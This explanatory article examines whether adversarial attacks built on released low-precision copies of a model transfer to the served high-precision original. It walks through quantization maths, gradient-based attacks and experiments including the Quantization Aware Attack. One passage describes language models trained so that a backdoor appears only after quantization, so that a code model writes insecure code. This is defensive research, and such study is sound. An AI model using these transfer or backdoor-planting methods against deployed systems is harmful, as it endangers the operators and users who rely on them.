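# Quantization designs that stop attacks on low-precision models from transferring to high-precision models

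## How a low-precision copy can expose the original model

Quantization makes a neural network smaller by storing and computing its numbers with fewer bits. Developers usually train a network at 16 or 32 bits per number and may then round it to eight, four or even two. A company can run the high-precision network on its own servers, where outsiders see only the answers, and release the rounded version for people to run themselves. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists data protection, delay and dependence on outside providers among the reasons organisations want language models on their own machines. Most consumer devices lack the memory to hold a large model at full precision, so the local version is usually rounded.

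Anyone who holds a low-precision copy can study it, find inputs that make it fail, and try the same inputs on the served high-precision model. Researchers have proposed several defences that might stop attacks that work at low precision from succeeding at high precision. Few experiments have tested exactly this, and much of the evidence comes from attacks transferred from high-precision models to low-precision ones.

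### Rounding the numbers

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes from a particular input. Developers can round either or both. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set out the usual scheme. In its simplest symmetric form it replaces a weight w by

q(w) = s × clamp(round(w / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

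where s is the step between neighbouring values and b is the bit-width, the number of bits per weight. The clamp pushes anything outside the available range back to the nearest end of it. Eight bits allow 256 different values, four bits allow 16, and two bits allow four.

With a step of 0.1 and four bits, the available values run from −0.8 to 0.7. Three weights then come out as follows.

| Original weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored integer | Value in the copy | Size of error |
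|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| −0.52 | −5.2 | −5 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Inside the range, the rounding error never exceeds half a step, here 0.05. A weight of 0.93 would fall outside the range and become 0.7, an error of 0.23. A wider step would extend the range but make rounding coarser within it.

Nagel and colleagues report that going from 32 bits to eight cuts the memory for these numbers by a factor of four and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. The loss of accuracy is often small. They applied post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model without retraining it, to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Its accuracy on the ImageNet test was 76.07% at 32 bits, 75.87% with 8-bit weights and activations, and 75.15% when the weights were reduced to four bits.

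Four-bit activations are harder to use without losing accuracy, so developers often use quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the network adapts to low precision. When Nagel and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of the smaller ResNet18 to four bits, its accuracy was 9.62% before such training and 68.41% after, compared with 69.68% at full precision.

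This kind of training needs gradients, which measure how fast the error changes as each number changes, and rounding destroys them. A graph of the rounding function is a staircase: its slope is zero on every tread and undefined at every jump. The straight-through estimator gets round the difficulty by rounding as normal when the network computes its answer, and then treating the rounding step as if it had slope one when the gradient comes back through it. (Values outside the range get slope zero.)

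An attacker can use the same technique to get approximate gradients from a copy with rounded activations. A bad approximation can make the model look harder to attack than it is, a problem researchers call gradient masking. If only the weights are rounded, the attacker doesn't need this technique, because the copy's output still changes gradually as the input changes.

### Attacks on inputs

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also requires the altered input to stay similar to the original. Researchers make "similar" precise with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attack may make. For images, the budget often limits how much each pixel value may change. In one test in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural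 Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019), changes of at most about 0.03, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), cut a full-precision image classifier's accuracy from 89% to 7%. The 7% is the model's robust accuracy, its accuracy on attacked inputs. Text is made of separate words or word-pieces, which can't be changed by 0.03, so attacks on language models need a different kind of budget.

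The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input and moves every input number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient)

Stronger versions take many small steps, recompute the gradient each time, and pull the result back whenever it strays outside the budget.

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which normally requires the model's weights. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and can typically only send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attackers have two main options. They can query the model many times to estimate which way to change the input, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need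 fewer than 1,000 queries. Or they can craft the attack on a different model whose weights they have and hope that it transfers to the target.

### Why rounding may leave an attack intact

A linear model shows why a rounded copy can be useful for crafting such an attack. The model multiplies three inputs by the three weights in the table, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The gradient of this score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so it is (0.34, −0.52, 0.07) for the original and (0.3, −0.5, 0.1) for the copy.

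Researchers usually compare such lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Here the similarity is about 0.998. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs, which also match in all three places.

For the input (1, 0.2, 0.5), the original model's score is 0.271 and the copy's is 0.25, so both output "yes". An attacker who has only the copy and can change each value by at most 0.3 lowers the first and third values by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3. The copy's score falls to −0.02 and the original's to −0.008, so both now output "no". The attacker could not have done better with the original weights, because the best attack within this limit depends only on the signs of the weights, which are the same in the copy.

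Although the two models are similar, an attack that only just succeeds on the copy can fail on the original. With a budget of 0.28, the same attack still flips the copy's answer, at −0.002, but the original stays at about 0.011 and keeps its answer. A sensible attacker therefore pushes the attack further than is needed to flip the copy.

The attacker can also work backwards from the copy to the original. Only weights between 0.25 and 0.35 round to 0.3, only those between −0.55 and −0.45 round to −0.5, and only those between 0.05 and 0.15 round to 0.1. Every original that could have produced this copy therefore has the same three signs, so the attack is the best one against all of them. Coarser rounding can turn a small weight into zero, but rounding to the nearest value never reverses a sign. With a step of 0.5, the copy's weights become 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The attacker no longer knows which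 way to move the third input and leaves it alone, but the attack still lowers the original's score by 0.86 per unit of budget, compared with 0.93 for the best possible attack.

Deep networks have no such guarantee, because their gradient depends on the weights of many layers multiplied together and on which internal units a given input switches on. Rounding disturbs both, and errors in early layers feed into later ones. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that two high-precision models can round to the same copy and still behave differently. The proof moves one weight within its rounding interval, which must change some output. This shows that a difference can exist, but not that an honestly trained model will differ much from its copy. How closely the gradients of real networks agree has to be measured. At eight bits, the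 gradients can agree as closely as in the toy example. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.998 between the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of a small network that classifies brain signals, and attacks transferred in both directions.

### From the released copy to the served model

Suppose a company serves a model at high precision, and an attacker gets a low-precision copy that the company released or someone leaked. The attacker runs the copy on private hardware and uses its gradients to refine a batch of adversarial examples until they reliably fool it. The company can't see this work because it receives no queries that it could log or block. The attacker sends the examples to the served model only after they are finished.

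The copy is the source model, and the served model is the target. The transfer success rate is the share of attacks crafted on the source that also work on the target.

In the ordinary transfer attack that NIST describes, the attacker must first train a substitute model, with no guarantee that it resembles the target. A released low-precision copy removes the need for that training, and it is made from the target's own weights. If the company used post-training quantization, the attacker knows the served model's architecture and can estimate every unclipped weight to within half a quantization step. Quantization-aware training makes these estimates less reliable, because the extra training moves the copy's weights away from those of the served model by an amount the attacker cannot determine from the copy.

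Low-precision copies of models do leak. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, an unknown user posted a language model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on or about 28 January 2024. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. In *miqu-1-70b*, the uploader, miqudev, supplied three files labeled as two, four and five bits. The smallest was 25.5 gigabytes, whereas 70 billion weights at 16 bits each would take up 140 gigabytes.

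Observers guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", after the French AI company Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had "leaked a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had built that model by retraining Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mensch did not ask for the files to be taken down but suggested that the uploader "might consider attribution".

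VentureBeat quotes a machine learning scientist who was already pointing readers to an "unquantized" version. The leaked files held only rounded weights, so converting them back to a 16-bit format cannot recover the digits that rounding removed. The conversion still helps an attacker, because standard software can compute gradients through a 16-bit model. Neither outlet reported that anyone used the files to attack a Mistral service, so the episode is evidence only for the first step of the threat.

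### Two neighbouring problems

Many studies of quantization and attacks look at transfer from high precision to low. Bernhard and colleagues mainly considered an attacker who uses a well-known full-precision network to fool a rounded version inside a phone or a sensor. Huang and colleagues likewise describe attackers who craft examples on a smooth full-precision model because the rounded target gives poor gradients. Their results may not hold in reverse. NIST, summarising earlier research, notes that transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the source model is. Swapping the two models changes both. A rounded network might be a poor source because its gradients are misleading, but an easy target because its rounding errors add to the attacker's perturbation.

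Attackers can also plant bad behaviour in a model that appears only after quantization. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained language models to misbehave, worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and retrained the models to behave well within those limits. One of them, StarCoder-3b, wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision but 2.8% of the time at eight bits. Dardini and colleagues have since planted a similar flaw in translation models, which swapped "friend" and "enemy" in up to 85% of cases, but only after rounding. To defend against such attacks, Li, Cai and colleagues proposed EFRAP in *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024). It disrupts the planted arrangement of weights by rounding selected weights up when the nearest value is down, or the reverse. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it cut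 the success rate of hidden triggers from 97–100% to under 3%. EFRAP protects users who quantize a model from an untrusted source, but it has no planted arrangement to disrupt when the model's owner is honest and the attacker alters only the inputs. It also leaves the high-precision model unchanged and deliberately keeps the copy's internal outputs close to the original's, which preserves the similarity that may let attacks transfer.

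### The defender's dilemma

People want the low-precision copy because it answers as the original does, and engineers judge a quantization method by how little it changes the model. Nagel and colleagues describe some methods that round each weight up or down so as to minimise the difference between a layer's outputs before and after rounding. Improving such methods gives users a more faithful copy, but it may also give an attacker a more faithful stand-in for the served model.

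In the linear example, the defender cannot change the copy's gradients without changing its outputs, because two linear models with three inputs that agree on three independent examples have identical weights. With a deep network, a copy could in principle match the original on ordinary inputs but have different gradients, so that different small changes would cause errors in each. Egashira and colleagues showed that deliberate training can make a model and its rounded copy differ greatly in one chosen behaviour while both stay useful for other work. To protect the served model, a defender would need the two to differ in their vulnerability to attacks in general, without spoiling the copy.

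A company can retrain or alter a copy before releasing it, but it cannot recall one that others have already downloaded. The miqu files were still on Hugging Face ten months after the upload. Once a faithful copy has been released or leaked, the defender can change only the served model.

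## The 2019 experiment that found weak transfer between bit-widths

In 2019 Bernhard and colleagues trained image classifiers at bit-widths from 1 to 32, crafted attacks on each and tried them on the others. They reported "very poor transferability" in both directions, which suggested that attacks prepared on a low-precision copy might not work well on a high-precision model. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) describes an earlier study in which attacks did transfer between compressed and uncompressed models, although their success depended heavily on the model, the compression method and the attack.

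### The networks and the attacks

Bernhard and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. They trained one 32-bit network and eight low-precision networks on each dataset. The low-precision networks had weights of one, two, three or four bits, and activations that were either rounded to the same number of bits or left at 32. All nine networks had the same architecture, and their first and last layers kept full precision.

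These networks were trained with quantization in the loop, using the straight-through estimator to compute gradients. The 32-bit networks reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96% on SVHN, and most of the others came within two points of those figures. The exceptions were the networks with one-bit weights and one-bit activations, which reached only 79% and 89%.

The five attacks differed in how they searched for a harmful change:

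- The fast gradient sign method and its many-step version, the basic iterative method (100 steps here), could change each pixel by up to 0.03.
- SPSA also keeps to 0.03 but needs no gradients. It nudges all the pixels at random and estimates the slope from the change in the output.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the shortest change that makes the model wrong, where length means the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes.
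- ZOO is a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that estimates the slope one pixel at a time.

Both gradient-free attacks need many queries, but someone with a private copy can query it as often as they like.

### What crossed from low precision to high

The paper is mainly about attacks on small devices, so its figures for low-to-high transfer are in the appendix. The table gives the accuracy of the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network on attacked images. Lower accuracy means the attacks transferred better.

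| Network used to craft the attack | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 32-bit network itself | 12% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 46% | 32% | 36% | 33% |
| 3-bit weights and activations | 49% | 38% | 25% | 42% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 45% | 30% | 29% | 57% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 82% | 88% | 77% | 81% |
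| 4-bit weights only | 47% | 31% | 39% | 34% |
| 3-bit weights only | 46% | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| 2-bit weights only | 47% | 34% | 32% | 41% |
| 1-bit weights only | 33% | 20% | 14% | 29% |

Most of this transfer is weak only compared with a direct attack. Attacks built with the basic iterative method on the network with four-bit weights and activations cut the 32-bit network's accuracy from 89% to 32%, a loss of 57 points. A direct attack lowered accuracy by 82 points, so an attacker who had only the four-bit network could do about 70% as much damage. On SVHN the figure was 45%, because the transferred attack left accuracy at 55% and the direct one left it at 5%.

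Small differences in the table mean little. For every attack except the one-step method, Bernhard and colleagues used 1,000 random test images, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. They also trained only one network for each setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Attacks made on the network with one-bit weights and activations barely transferred. Some were weak even against that network. For example, the basic iterative method only lowered its accuracy from 79% to 66%, which the authors attribute to gradient masking. SPSA lowered it to 16%, but the same images left the 32-bit network at 81%, so transfer was poor even when the attack worked on the one-bit network. However, the one-bit network is also a poor substitute for the original because its accuracy on unmodified images is ten points lower.

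The 32-bit network kept an accuracy of 93% or more against ZOO attacks made on each of the low-precision models. That is higher than its accuracy on clean images, so the ZOO figures must have been calculated differently, perhaps by excluding images the network already got wrong.

The four attacks in the table transferred slightly better from the 32-bit network to the one with four-bit weights and activations than in the other direction, leaving the four-bit network with accuracies of 40%, 26%, 32% and 23%. The gap between directions was much wider for the network with one-bit weights and activations. The basic iterative method lowered that network's accuracy by 15 points when the attack came from the 32-bit network, but lowered the 32-bit network's accuracy by only one point when the attack came from the one-bit network.

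### Larger changes transferred better

The Carlini-Wagner attack normally stops once the model changes its answer. For the transfer tests, Bernhard and colleagues made it continue until the wrong class outscored the right one by a set margin. They tried five margins and, for each source model, reported the one whose attacks transferred best.

When the source network had one-bit weights and unrounded activations, direct attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average length of 0.57. The stronger versions that fooled the 32-bit network averaged 0.84 and reduced its accuracy to 14%. On SVHN, accuracy with this source also fell to 14%, compared with 49% for both the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods. However, the stronger attacks' largest change to any one pixel averaged about 0.1, three times what those two methods were allowed.

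*Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* found a similar pattern from high precision to low, with transfer falling as low as 52.05% as the changes became subtler. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give a reason in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that matches the earlier linear example. An attack that only just fools the source model may fail on the target, so an attack that uses its whole perturbation budget is more likely to transfer.

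### Quantization shift

Bernhard and colleagues gave two explanations for the weak transfer. One is quantization shift, in which a clean value and an attacked value round to the same number, so that the attacker's change disappears. For networks of two to four bits, their rounding rule for an activation a between 0 and 1 was

Q(a) = round((2^b − 1) × a) / (2^b − 1)

where b is the bit-width. Two bits allow only 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1. Suppose an activation is 0.40 on the clean image and an attack raises it.

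| | 32 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Weaker attack | 0.48 | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| Stronger attack | 0.52 | 0.533 | 0.667 |

At two bits, the weaker attack doesn't change this activation. The stronger one crosses a rounding threshold, so it changes the activation nearly three times as much as it does at 32 bits.

Rounding the weights can also cancel an attack. In an example from Bernhard and colleagues' slides, an attack makes the wrong class score higher than the right one at full precision, but the two classes tie when the weights are rounded.

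This explanation fits attacks on a low-precision target. A high-precision target doesn't do this rounding, so it can't erase the attacker's change in the same way. Instead, the attacker's low-precision copy may exaggerate the change. Suppose both networks change their answer when the activation in the table passes 0.6. The stronger attack then fools the two-bit network, where the activation reaches 0.667, but not the 32-bit network, where it reaches only 0.52. The attack relies on a jump that exists only in the copy, so the attacker can compensate by pushing the activation further.

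The low-to-high figures show little sign that rounding the activations mattered much at four bits. Attacks from the network with four-bit weights and activations left 46%, 32%, 36% and 33%, compared with 47%, 31%, 39% and 34% when only the weights had four bits.

### Gradient misalignment

The other explanation is that the networks are vulnerable to different input changes. Bernhard and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the networks' gradients on CIFAR-10 and found averages "relatively close to 0", so they concluded that the gradients were almost at right angles. The values closest to zero involved the network with one-bit weights and activations, which was also the worst source of transferable attacks.

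Demontis and colleagues show how the cosine enters into transfer. Write g_s and g_t for the gradients of the source's and target's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A small change δ to the input raises the target's loss by about δ · g_t, the sum of the products of their entries. If the change can have length e at most, the attacker's best step on the source is straight along its gradient:

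δ = e × g_s / ‖g_s‖

where the double bars mean length. Putting this step into the estimate for the target gives

rise in target's loss ≈ e × (g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖ = e × ‖g_t‖ × cosine

The cosine would be 1 if the attack used the target's own gradient, so to a first approximation it is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that transfers.

The fast gradient sign method limits the change to each pixel separately, so its effect on the target depends on how often the two gradients have the same sign, with more weight on pixels where the target's gradient is large. If all pixels mattered equally and the signs agreed on 55% of them, 55% of the changes would help the attack and 45% would hurt it, leaving a tenth of its direct effect.

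A cosine near zero can still indicate some agreement, because almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles when there are thousands of dimensions. The squared entries of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions they average 1/d. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one behaves like one of those entries, so its typical size is 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, so the typical chance value is about 0.018, and a cosine of 0.05 is nearly three times that. Random directions are also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, whereas a consistently positive cosine always helps the attacker.

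Whether 0.05 is enough depends on the length of the target's gradient. The fast gradient sign method used steps of length about 1.65 in these tests. If the target's gradient has length 10, the estimated rise in loss is 1.65 × 10 × 0.05, or about 0.83. The networks' loss was minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so this rise would cut a probability of 90% to about 39%, low enough that another class could have a higher probability. If the gradient had length 2, the probability would fall only to 76%.

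The real networks seem to have been less sensitive than the first of these targets. Direct Carlini-Wagner attacks on the 32-bit network had an average length of 0.58. If the loss rose linearly, a transferred step of 1.65 would need a cosine of about 0.35 to have the same effect. Yet one-step attacks from the four-bit networks roughly halved the 32-bit network's accuracy, even though the cosines were reported to be close to zero. The linear estimate probably misses much of the damage, because a deep network's loss is curved and its gradient can change within the length of the attack. The cosine may also be high for a group of images even though the average is low.

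### Why the cosine is not enough

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces. They found that transfer depended on the length of the target's gradient, its alignment with the source's gradient, and how much the source's loss varied when the source was trained on different samples of data. An attack that exploits a quirk of one training run may not work on another network. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting every detail of its training data. The loss of simpler, more strongly regularised models varied less, and attacks built on them tended to transfer better.

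*TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks so that an attack on one does not fool the rest, adds limits on how likely transfer is. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, it proves that

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_s + ξ_t) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²]

Here ξ_s and ξ_t are the two models' average losses on clean inputs, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss either model gives the attacker's chosen answer on a clean input. The attack has length at most ε, no gradient is longer than B, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. β caps how quickly the gradients can change as the input changes, so a low β means a smooth model. The limit holds only when the expression in square brackets is positive.

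Changing the gradients from perfectly aligned (S = 1) to perpendicular (S = 0) reduces the coefficient of εB from 2 to about 1.71 but leaves βε² unchanged. If β is large, the expression in brackets can be zero or negative even when the gradients are perpendicular, and the theorem then does not guarantee any protection. Two models' decision boundaries can be very close together even if their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

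*TRS* also reports a test on CIFAR-10, in which a group of networks trained only to keep their gradients at right angles to one another had 0% accuracy against a 50-step attack with a budget of 0.01. Training for smoothness as well raised this to 50.5%. The attacker could inspect every network in the group, so this was not a test of transfer from a released copy, but it does show that low cosines between gradients can give little protection on their own.

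The theorem doesn't apply to the networks tested in 2019, so their low cosine similarities don't guarantee weak transfer. The networks used ReLUs, whose gradients jump at the threshold, so no finite smoothness constant β exists. Rounding the activations makes the output jump too.

### The effect of separate training

Bernhard and colleagues trained the nine networks for each dataset separately. Separately trained networks can have different weights and gradients even if neither is rounded. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that fails against the same kind of complex classifier trained on different data. Isolating the effect of rounding would require measuring how well attacks transfer between two separately trained 32-bit networks, but Bernhard and colleagues trained only one for each dataset.

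The paper's tables suggest that rounding the weights was not what protected the 32-bit network. The rounding step is five times finer with four-bit weights than with two-bit weights, so rounding error should matter much less. But when the activations were left unrounded, transfer to the 32-bit network hardly changed. The fast gradient sign method left 47% accuracy in both cases, and the basic iterative method left 34% with two-bit weights and 31% with four-bit weights. The network with one-bit weights and unrounded activations was the best low-precision source for all four attacks in the table, on both datasets, even though its weights were rounded most coarsely.

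The one-bit networks used a different training method from the others, which may partly explain this. Bernhard and colleagues also note that quantization acts as a regulariser during training, and regularised models tend to be better sources of transferable attacks. Separate training could explain the results at least as well as rounding does.

Most released copies are made by rounding the served model, and their gradients may be much closer to the original's. For example, Rehman and Shafique reported a cosine of 0.998 for an eight-bit network. But attacks on a copy made from the original do not always transfer well. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) made eight-bit copies of three ImageNet classifiers and adjusted them with two rounds of quantization-aware training. They attacked the copies in 20 steps, with a budget of about 0.03, using 3,000 images that the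 models had classified correctly.

The attacks fooled the copies on about 98% of the images, but the originals still answered correctly on 30.2% to 50.9%, so the transfer success rate was roughly 50% to 70%. The 2019 result falls in the same range. In that experiment, attacks created with the basic iterative method on the network with four-bit weights and activations eliminated 64% of the 32-bit network's correct answers. The datasets and networks were too different for a close comparison, but attacking a copy made from the original gave no obvious advantage here.

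The extra training may partly explain the weak transfer. Hao and colleagues found that more than two rounds of it made the quantized copy and the original disagree more often without making the copy more accurate. A cleaner test would round a finished network without retraining it, then compare how well attacks transfer from that copy and from a separately trained network of the same bit-width.

Hao and colleagues wanted attacks that would fool the quantized model on a phone but not the company's original, which engineers use for checking. Attacks that raised the quantized model's error while holding down the original's succeeded on 92.3% to 97% of images. So even at eight bits, the quantized and original models had many weaknesses they did not share.

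Attackers with only the copy could also exploit this by training a full-precision stand-in for the original to imitate the copy. They used the stand-in to predict which attacks the original would resist, and succeeded on 71.1% to 96.2% of images. An attacker who wants to fool the served model could use such a stand-in to look for weaknesses that the copy and the original share. However, where possible, the stand-ins started from the same public weights as the originals, an advantage that an attacker on a private model would not have.

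If separate training weakens transfer, a company could train its low-precision release from scratch instead of rounding the served model. The 2019 figures suggest that this would reduce the damage but not prevent it. Against the basic iterative method, the 32-bit network kept 32% accuracy when the attacks were built on the separately trained network with four-bit weights and activations, compared with 7% when they were built on the 32-bit network itself. In later experiments, some low-precision models were effective sources of attacks.

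## Low-precision models as effective sources of attacks

In experiments after 2019, some low-precision networks were good sources of attacks. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built attacks on two-bit image classifiers, and about nine in ten of those attacks fooled the 32-bit versions. They argue that the earlier finding of poor transfer holds only when the source and target have the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers), but their figures suggest that it doesn't hold well even then.

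### Two-bit sources and 32-bit targets

Yang and colleagues tested two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, at 32, eight, five, four, three and two bits. They generated attacks from the 32-bit and two-bit versions with MIM, a many-step method that carries part of each step's direction into the next. The perturbation budget was 16/255 (about 0.063) of the range from black to white, twice what Bernhard and colleagues allowed in 2019.

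This table gives the transfer success rates between versions of the same network.

| Source → target network | 32-bit target | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 100% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 85.4% |
| 2-bit ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 91.8% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 32-bit ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | 100% | 99.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 76.7% |
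| 2-bit ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker with only the two-bit version could fool the 32-bit ResNet-18 91.8% of the time and the 32-bit ResNet-34 87.3% of the time. Attacks in the opposite direction succeeded less often, at 85.4% and 76.7%. Hao and colleagues had earlier found that only about 50% to 70% of attacks transferred from eight-bit copies to the originals, but their attack budget was about half as large, which probably explains much of the difference.

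The success rates change most sharply between five and eight bits. Attacks from the two-bit ResNet-18 fooled the five-bit version 99.2% of the time but the eight-bit version only 92.1%. Attacks from the 32-bit version fooled the eight-bit version 99.0% of the time but the five-bit version only 90.3%, and their success rate fell only another five points between five bits and two. For ResNet-34, the change between five and eight bits is even sharper.

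This may be because transfer depends more on a shared training history than on the number of bits. Yang and colleagues used the quantization method from *Additive Powers-of-Two Quantization* (Li, Dong and Wang, 2019), which trains the five-bit network starting from a finished full-precision network, and the four-bit network starting from the five-bit one. If Yang and colleagues continued this way down to two bits, their networks of five bits and below are closely related, which would explain the near-perfect transfer among them. The eight-bit networks behave more like rounded copies of the 32-bit ones, with little or no retraining.

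Yang and colleagues report no attacks built on the eight-bit networks, which most closely match a typical released copy. Attacks built on the 32-bit networks fooled the eight-bit ones 99% of the time, so the two versions of each network must have nearly the same weaknesses. Attacks built on the eight-bit networks would therefore probably transfer well to the 32-bit ones, at least with this budget.

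### When the architectures differ

The next table gives the results for sources and targets with different architectures.

| Source → target network | 32-bit target | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 89.7% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 80.6% |
| 2-bit ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 91.9% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| 32-bit ResNet-18 → ResNet-34 | 83.3% | 82.1% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 78.2% |
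| 2-bit ResNet-18 → ResNet-34 | 80.8% | 81.0% | 79.5% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 89.2% |

The two-bit ResNet-34 was a better source of attacks than the 32-bit ResNet-34 against every version of ResNet-18. The two-bit ResNet-18 was better than the 32-bit ResNet-18 against the lower-precision versions of ResNet-34 but slightly worse against the 32-bit and eight-bit versions. Yang and colleagues mention only the 32-bit exception. The advantage of a two-bit source was largest when the target also had few bits. Against the 32-bit ResNet-18, it was about two points.

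Attacks from the two-bit ResNet-34 fooled the 32-bit ResNet-18 91.9% of the time, and attacks from ResNet-18's own two-bit version fooled it 91.8% of the time. An attacker would have gained nothing by obtaining the two-bit version of the target instead of a two-bit network with a different architecture. When ResNet-34 was the target, however, attacks from its own two-bit version succeeded four percentage points more often than attacks from the best ResNet-18 source.

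Yang and colleagues also tested the attacks on seven other 32-bit classifiers. Their table comparing individual bit-widths seems to swap the labels of the two source models, because the results listed under ResNet-18 match those given for ResNet-34 elsewhere in the paper. With the labels corrected, attacks from the two-bit ResNet-34 were more effective than those from its 32-bit version against all seven targets. Attacks from the two-bit ResNet-18 were more effective than those from its 32-bit version against five targets, but less effective against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which are larger models in the same family.

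### Mixing rounded and unrounded activations

An attack built on a two-bit network may rely on jumps at rounding thresholds that a 32-bit target doesn't have. If the attacker uses unrounded activations at the next step, the gradient no longer reflects those jumps. Alternating between rounded and unrounded activations favours changes that work with both.

The Quantization Aware Attack, or QAA, does this with a single network. Its weights stay at two bits while its activations alternate between two bits and 32. Before the attack, the network is trained for one extra pass over the training data, alternating in the same way, so that it gives sensible answers in both states. Yang and colleagues didn't alternate the weights in this version because some of the network's layers rescale values by their usual mean and spread. Those statistics differ greatly between two-bit and 32-bit weights, so the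 same layers can't work for both. The activations are easier to switch because they are rounded after the rescaling.

The table shows how much each part of the method contributed. The figures are average success rates for MIM attacks from ResNet-34 against the seven 32-bit classifiers.

| Source | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 32-bit network | 58.2% |
| Ordinary two-bit network | 65.4% |
| QAA network, activations always at 32 bits | 66.4% |
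| QAA network, activations always at two bits | 71.0% |
| QAA network, alternating | 79.1% |

About a third of the 21-point gain came from replacing the 32-bit network with an ordinary two-bit one, and the rest came from the extra training and the alternation. All seven targets had different architectures from the source, so these gains do not show how much QAA would help against the 32-bit version of the same network.

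Adding QAA to five more elaborate attacks raised their average success against the same targets by 4.6 to 12.3 points. The strongest attack, which already succeeded 88.9% of the time, gained the least. Against nine quantized targets, adding QAA to MIM and these five attacks raised success by 2.6 to 31.1 points. On CIFAR-10, QAA raised the success of a standard many-step attack on 32-bit networks from 57.2% to 74.7% with one source and from 42.8% to 72.3% with another.

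Yang and colleagues tested another version on VGG-16, an older image classifier, using post-training quantization without extra training. It switches the weights as well as the activations between their rounded and original values. MIM's average success against six networks other than VGG-16 rose from 48.1% to 54.1%. Unlike the version with two-bit weights, this one needs the original's unrounded weights, so someone with only a released copy could not use it as described.

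### Gradients and flat regions

Yang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of ResNet-34 sources and those of 16 targets with various architectures and bit-widths. The average was 0.1180 for the 32-bit source, 0.1186 at four bits, 0.1196 at two bits and 0.1250 for QAA. Their images had 299 × 299 pixels in three colour channels, or 268,203 values, so two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002. The averages for all four sources were about 60 times that.

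A step that has a cosine of 0.12 with the target's gradient can be a strong attack on an image this large. Changing every number in the image by 0.063 makes a step of length 32.5, which at that cosine moves the image about 3.9 along the gradient. That is more than twice the full length of the steps in the 2019 tests.

The differences between the sources are much harder to link to their success. QAA's cosine was only 6% higher than the 32-bit network's, while its success rate against the seven classifiers was 36% higher. Yang and colleagues call the difference in cosine statistically significant because the standard deviation in their experiment was less than a billionth. Such a small deviation shows that the calculation is repeatable, but gives little indication of how much the cosine would vary between newly trained networks.

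Their other explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the attacked image. If an attack reaches a narrow peak in the source model's loss, the same image could have a much lower loss on the target model, whose peak may be in a slightly different place. This small shift matters less if the source's loss is high over a broad, flat region.

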